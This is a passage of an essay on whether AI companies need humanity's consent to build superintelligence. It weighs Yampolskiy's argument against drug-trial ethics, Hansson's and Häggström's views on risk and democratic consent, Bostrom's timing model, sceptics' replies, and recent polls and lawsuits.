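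So in 2006 nobody could have told the volunteers what the drug would do to them. If consent required understanding that, no consent form could have made the trial ethical, and the same would be true of many other first-in-human trials. The official reports on the disaster did not go that far. They consistently criticized the information volunteers received and the process for obtaining consent, according to *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet*, and researchers can improve both. *TGN1412* also describes scientific failings. The monkeys had shown a low-level version of the same reaction, TeGenero had run too few tests on human cells, and its method of choosing a starting dose proved dangerously wrong. An expert group chaired by Gordon Duff recommended changes, such as waiting to see how the first volunteer responds before dosing the next, and first-in-human trials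 continued.

Some later volunteers seem to have been much happier with what they learned than the 2006 volunteers were. *Volunteer feedback and perceptions after participation* reports a survey taken after a first-in-human trial of an Ebola vaccine. Everyone who responded said the staff had kept them clearly informed, and 5% had found the form hard to understand. Feeling informed is weaker evidence of understanding than a test of what people know.

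The London volunteers' consent was probably defective because they didn't understand risks that someone could have explained to them. Their case supports Yampolskiy's premise that consent requires comprehension, but only on a modest reading. His conclusion depends on a much stronger reading, in which people must comprehend what even the experts don't know.

### Is superintelligence like a new drug?

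Yampolskiy has a good reply, which is that the London volunteers were far better placed than the public would be with a superintelligence. Although their right to withdraw was of little use once the drug was in their veins, they were asked beforehand and could have refused.

The harm was also limited to the people in the trial. Even if all six had died, doctors would have learned from it and everyone else would have been safer. Yampolskiy made the same contrast on the Lex Fridman Podcast when he compared general AI with cybersecurity. A person whose account has been hacked can get a new password, but there is no second attempt after an extinction.

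Volunteers in a drug trial can judge their odds from animal tests and from a long history of other first-in-human trials, very few of which have put anyone in intensive care. Superintelligence has no such history. AI companies do test their weaker models first, but such tests can miss a danger. Monkeys tolerated TGN1412 before it put human volunteers in intensive care, and the step from today's models to a superintelligence could easily be bigger than the step from monkeys to people.

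Manson and O'Neill's account suggests another difference, probably the most important one for consent. The volunteers didn't know what the drug would do to them, but they knew that the researchers would infuse a measured dose of a particular substance. Agreeing to superintelligence would mean agreeing to whatever the system later did. That waiver would have no limits, and a person signing it couldn't list even roughly which protections they were giving up.

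These differences make consent to superintelligence much harder to obtain and would make it foolish for most people to give, but I don't think they make it impossible.

Suppose a seriously ill woman is told that nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, that expert estimates of the chance it kills everyone range from near zero to near certainty, and that no one could back out. She decides that the hope of a cure is worth the risk. Her decision may be terrible, but she has understood the main fact about it, which is how little anyone knows. Her agreement still wouldn't bind her neighbor, but that problem is separate from whether she understood the risk.

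### Research without consent

Yampolskiy also assumes that experimenting on people without their consent is always unethical. Research ethics recognizes exceptions, and two of them could conceivably apply to AI.

In the United States, an ethics board can waive consent for a study that poses minimal risk, meaning roughly no more than the risks of daily life or a routine medical examination. The researchers also have to show that they couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver and that it won't harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, they tell the subjects afterwards. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued in 2014 that a board could plausibly have approved Facebook's news-feed experiment on these terms. Much of what AI companies do to their users, such as comparing two wordings of a chatbot's answers, would qualify just as easily. Building a superintelligence would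 not qualify, even though it may be impracticable to ask eight billion people, because no one who takes a 1% chance of extinction seriously could call the risk minimal.

The other exception is for emergencies. American rules let researchers test a treatment on patients who are in immediate danger and can't respond, if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the patients themselves stand to benefit. The researchers must consult the community beforehand and publicize the study, and an independent committee monitors the results. In the 2000s, ambulance crews in several American cities gave badly injured patients an experimental blood substitute called PolyHeme under these rules. Residents could opt out by wearing a bracelet.

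Doctors can skip consent in an emergency when the patient is unconscious and will die before anyone can ask. An AI enthusiast could argue that the whole world is in an emergency, since tens of millions of people die every year and a superintelligence might save many of them. But most of the eight billion people are conscious and can be asked. People can also opt out of some emergency trials in advance by wearing a bracelet, and they have no similar way to opt out of a superintelligence.

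So the premise is false as Yampolskiy states it, but he can easily repair it. He could say instead that it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk in an experiment without their consent when they are able to give or refuse it. Neither exception is a counterexample to this version.

### The problem of narrow AI

The phrase "by definition" is harder for him to defend. If people can't consent to a system because it is unexplainable and unpredictable, the same should be true of any system with those properties, and by his own account narrow AI often has them. The mortgage network and Deep Blue are both narrow AI, and Yampolskiy wrote that unpredictability is "practically observable" in narrow systems that outperform people. He did say that very simple narrow systems, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, are fully explainable, but the protein-structure predictors he wants companies to build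 are large neural networks and far more complex.

Yampolskiy also describes human beings as "black boxes" who make up reasons for their decisions after the fact, so if opacity alone ruled out consent, nobody could consent to an operation that depended on a surgeon's judgment.

He could answer that a narrow system's output is limited even if its workings are obscure. A mortgage network approves or rejects an application. A protein predictor produces a structure, which a chemist can check in the laboratory before anyone makes a drug from it. People can understand the range of what might go wrong and consent to that. They can't do so with a superintelligence, because there is no obvious limit to what it might do.

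This distinction is sensible, but it shifts the argument from opacity to the range and size of the possible harm. He made much the same point to Fridman, saying that a failing system does damage in proportion to its capabilities.

Opacity can be separated from the size of the possible harm. A completely opaque network that recommends films might need no permission beyond that of its users. But it would be monstrous to set off a bomb with exactly a 1% chance of killing everyone without asking them, even if they could all understand the risk. Consent matters so much in the second case because of the size of the harm, while opacity only makes it harder for consent to be informed. A superintelligence might well be both opaque and capable of such harm, but that depends on how dangerous and how controllable it would be, which no definition of consent can settle.

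## Who may accept the risk for everyone, and how have others answered him?

Yampolskiy's other complaint, "You don't get to make that choice for us", is about who decides. The obvious remedy, getting each person's consent, is almost never possible when a risk falls on everyone at once.

### Eight thousand refusals

In medicine, informed consent gives one person a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a patient with no medical training can stop some treatments even if many expert doctors object. The veto works because refusing treatment mostly affects the patient.

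When people share a risk, one person's veto decides the matter for everyone. If only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals among eight billion people, and any one of them would be enough. For an even chance that nobody refused, each person's probability of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion. More than two billion of the eight billion are children, so someone else would have to answer for them.

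Most shared risks would fail this test, including ones that hardly anyone objects to. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that you could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. We would constantly block each other and create what he calls "a society of stalemates".

In 2006 Hansson argued that informed consent is the wrong concept for groups. Planners often can't say exactly who belongs to the affected group. Asking for consent also comes too late, because the public can only accept or reject a finished proposal when it should have helped develop the alternatives. With superintelligence the affected group is clearly everyone, but the problem of timing remains. A yes-or-no question about superintelligence leaves out the option Yampolskiy prefers, which is to build narrow AI instead.

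So there is a good reason to think the labs "cannot get consent", whether or not AI is explainable. The problem for Yampolskiy is that the same reason applies equally to a motorway. If the lack of unanimous consent made a project wrong, nearly every large project would be wrong.

### When may anyone put others at risk?

Hansson instead begins with a right not to be exposed to danger by other people, then asks what can override it. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) notes that many philosophers accept such a right, but that spelling it out leads to notorious puzzles.

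One puzzle is how small a risk has to be before it stops violating the right. If any chance of killing someone violates it, nobody may drive. A cut-off would allow driving, but Hansson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, objects that people who believe in rights think stealing even a pin violates a right, so they have no principled place to put a cut-off for small probabilities either.

Another approach is to add up the benefits and risks for everyone and allow whatever comes out positive. Hansson thinks this ignores who bears the risk. In his example, gas is leaking in a factory and only one person at hand can repair it. If the manager sends the repairman in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager releases the gas outside, 10,000 neighbors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, or ten expected deaths in total. Sending in the repairman minimizes expected deaths, but Hansson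 thinks a rational manager could decline because it would be unfair to the repairman.

Hansson proposes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving can pass this test. Other drivers endanger me, but I am allowed to drive too, and we are all better off than we would be without cars.

It is less clear that frontier AI would pass. The people who run the companies impose the risk on everyone and stand to receive far more of the profits than most of those they endanger. Hansson remarks that it matters morally whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune for myself, which is close to Yampolskiy's accusation against Altman. (Altman would presumably die in the catastrophe as well, but risking his own life doesn't entitle him to risk anyone else's.)

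Still, the rule could permit building superintelligence. If the danger were small and the benefits were large and widely shared, a poor woman with a fatal disease might gain much more than she risked. But if doom is nearly certain, as Yampolskiy believes, no way of sharing the profits would make the project good for her. Whether Hansson's rule permits the project therefore depends on an estimate of the danger, but in either case the builders must justify the risk to each person they expose.

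### Could a vote replace unanimous consent?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) applies Hansson's argument to the AI companies. He accepts that giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, but thinks the companies still need democratic consent from the population. That would take elections with AI risk at the center of the campaigns and voters well informed about it. He says neither exists at present.

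Even if 60% of the world voted for superintelligence, the 3.2 billion people who declined would face the risk anyway. Majorities often impose small risks on minorities, for example when they approve an airport, but many people think there are things a majority may not do to a minority, and exposing them to a substantial chance of death is plausibly one of them.

Another problem with laws is that the United States Congress represents about 4% of the people who would bear the risk. A treaty could cover many more, but the citizens of some countries that signed it would never have chosen their governments. The United States government has accepted such a risk on its own before. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues thought it very unlikely, and the three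 who studied it agreed, but they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The project went ahead without asking the public or the rest of the world.

Any permission would also need a limit on the total risk. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development causes extinction. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Voters who agreed to 2% would therefore have to apply that limit to all companies and models combined, and somebody would have to track the total risk.

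Banning superintelligence takes much less authority than permitting it. A country that allows it puts foreigners' lives at risk, whereas a country that bans it at home may delay some cures they would have liked but doesn't endanger them. So an ordinary national law would be enough to stop a country's own labs, while no existing institution could clearly give them permission on behalf of the whole world. This seems to me a better basis for Yampolskiy's complaint than any argument from the definition of consent.

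### Allies, and a partial concession

Others share Yampolskiy's complaint about consent. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who now campaigns on the effects of technology, told Bartlett in November 2025 that the public had not agreed to let a handful of people decide for eight billion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, compares the companies to people playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth without asking them. Russell's argument doesn't depend on Yampolskiy's near-certainty of disaster, because a one-in-six chance of death is already far too high to impose on someone else.

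No AI company appears to have answered Yampolskiy's charge directly. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closest to a concession in a November 2025 interview on the American news program *60 Minutes*. When asked who had elected him and Altman, he said no one had. He added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he favors regulation.

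That concedes a good deal, since Amodei doesn't think the danger is negligible either. According to Häggström, Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25% in a 2023 interview. But Amodei concluded that governments should regulate the companies, while Yampolskiy concludes that the companies should stop. Regulation would answer Yampolskiy's complaint if a government had the authority to accept the risk for everyone. Otherwise the companies would still be imposing the same risk, though under better supervision.

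### If one lab stops, won't another carry on?

The companies' defenders often say that stopping would only leave the choice to a rival. If someone is going to build superintelligence whatever a given lab does, that lab can only affect how large the risk is. Suppose a careful lab would have a 20% chance of killing everyone and a careless one 30%. The difference is 800 million lives in expectation, so the careful lab would not help the public by staying out on principle.

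Yampolskiy replies that it does not matter who builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, because an American one would be as deadly as a Chinese one and nobody would gain by building it first. He is right if the danger is what he thinks it is. But his reply depends on the two risks being nearly equal, so it won't persuade someone who thinks careful builders have a much better chance of avoiding disaster.

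The argument from rivalry has another weakness, however dangerous the system is. Rivalry may excuse a lab for racing while others race, but it also gives that lab a strong reason to want an enforceable agreement under which everyone stops. Häggström compares the companies' conduct to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone acts that way. He also thinks Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world.

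The industry's history makes the excuse of competition harder to accept, because each new company gave the others another rival to cite. In Häggström's account, DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI.

An agreement to ban the research could still fail if governments cheated, moved the work into military programs or accused each other of cheating until a conflict broke out. But that risk doesn't give anyone permission to go ahead without a ban.

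### Bostrom on the deaths that delay allows

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book helped make the danger of superintelligence a respectable subject, so his case for building it fairly soon surprised many people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) cites an article by Yampolskiy and Tam Hunt only to reject its comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of these deaths.

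His simplest model counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance that it goes badly, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

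which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

A 1-in-35 chance of the good outcome is enough to break even because life in that outcome would be 35 times as long as the life people already expect. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and he builds other versions of the model that allow for this caution. In those versions, the best delay is generally somewhat longer, but seldom very long.

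He also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. The longer the wait, the lower the risk at launch, but the more people die of ordinary causes first. In the basic version of this model, the best time to launch is when the remaining chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If the danger falls by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, people should wait about nine years and then launch. Starting from 20%, they should wait about eight months. In both cases they would launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone, or about 1.5 billion deaths in expectation.

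In Bostrom's analysis, long delays are best only when the initial danger is very high and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly until they have the capability and then perhaps pause briefly before using it fully. He lists many ways a longer pause could backfire, including badly designed rules, secret programs and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

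The paper doesn't address consent, and that omission matters most for Yampolskiy's complaint. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to the omission and calls it "shockingly elitist". He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that most people, if asked how much risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would name no figure and think the question was crazy. He previously left the size of the necessary majority open, but now asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population".

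Bostrom's comparison to surgery makes the omission stand out, because surgeons ask for their patients' consent. Operating on a patient who has refused is assault, even if the odds are excellent. Humanity also consists of many patients with different interests. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people, and he considers giving extra weight to the worse off. That would balance their interests, but a healthy 20-year-old hasn't agreed to a 19% chance of death just because an 80-year-old would benefit from taking it.

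Bostrom could reply that the 80-year-old didn't agree to a ban either, and she may die because of it. If consent matters, the people who want to wait aren't the only ones who should be asked. I think the best response is that her illness would kill her, not the ban, and that she has no general right to make others run a grave risk so that she can be cured. Someone who thinks that allowing a death is as bad as causing one will reject this distinction and find Bostrom's calculation much more persuasive.

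He may not consider the calculation decisive. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a reply that appears to be his says he would not endorse this stance all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible view. A critic there expected people to quote the paper as an argument for acceleration anyway.

### The sceptics' answer

Other critics deny that there is a catastrophic risk worth asking about. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that predictions of doom are speculative and that a well-funded movement and a credulous press have given them too much attention. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would spread slowly, as electricity did, and that people could keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. By late 2026 they called AI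 transformative but still expected people and institutions to set the pace of its effects.

If they are right, the demand for worldwide permission mostly disappears, because nobody should be able to stop a technology merely by imagining that it could kill everyone. Häggström similarly grants that nobody needs the world's permission to cross the street, even though doing so has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War.

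But only people who think the risk is tiny can give this answer. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so they can't reasonably use the sceptics' reply when asked who gave them permission. The sceptics' case also doesn't cover the smaller harms that AI already does to people who never chose to use it. The usual remedies for those harms are regulation and the right to sue.

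### Trying to ask the public

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized an open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions correspond fairly well to Yampolskiy's two complaints. He would go further, since he doesn't believe anyone can ever meet the condition on safety.

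*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeated both conditions in March. It also says that decisions about AI's role in transforming society require democratic support, and it calls for independent reviewers who could prohibit some highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them. Yampolskiy proposed something similar in 2013. The signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, although Microsoft had announced a superintelligence team under his leadership a few months earlier.

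Neither document explains what would count as public buy-in. A majority of Americans might be enough, or it might take a majority in most countries. The question matters because campaigners on both sides will probably cite whatever polls suit them.

Polls so far suggest that Americans are wary. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. The campaign behind the declaration surveyed 1,004 likely voters and reported that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe. It also reported that 80% preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI. The campaign had an interest in the result, and few people would object to the condition "until proven safe".

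A poll isn't consent, however carefully the pollsters word it. A respondent gives an opinion and doesn't authorize anyone to do anything. Nobody has to explain the risks to her first, and if she says no, the work continues. The 1,004 Americans polled also can't waive the rights of other Americans, much less those of people in Nigeria or Japan. If the results had gone the other way, and 64% had said that AI was developing too *slowly*, the labs would have had popular support but not the consent of the people who disagreed.

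"Too fast" isn't a clear refusal either, since someone might want superintelligence in 30 years but not in three. But the polls can weaken the claim that the public has silently agreed. A person can use a chatbot every day and still want its maker to slow down, so the fact that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots doesn't establish acceptance, though a defender of the labs might take it that way.

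In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Unlike a poll, a court can order a company to stop. But the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, *Claims Journal* reported, so the court could rule for either side without deciding whether the companies needed eight billion people's consent. Even if the nonprofits won completely, the ruling would bind only the companies they sued, and rivals in China could carry on.
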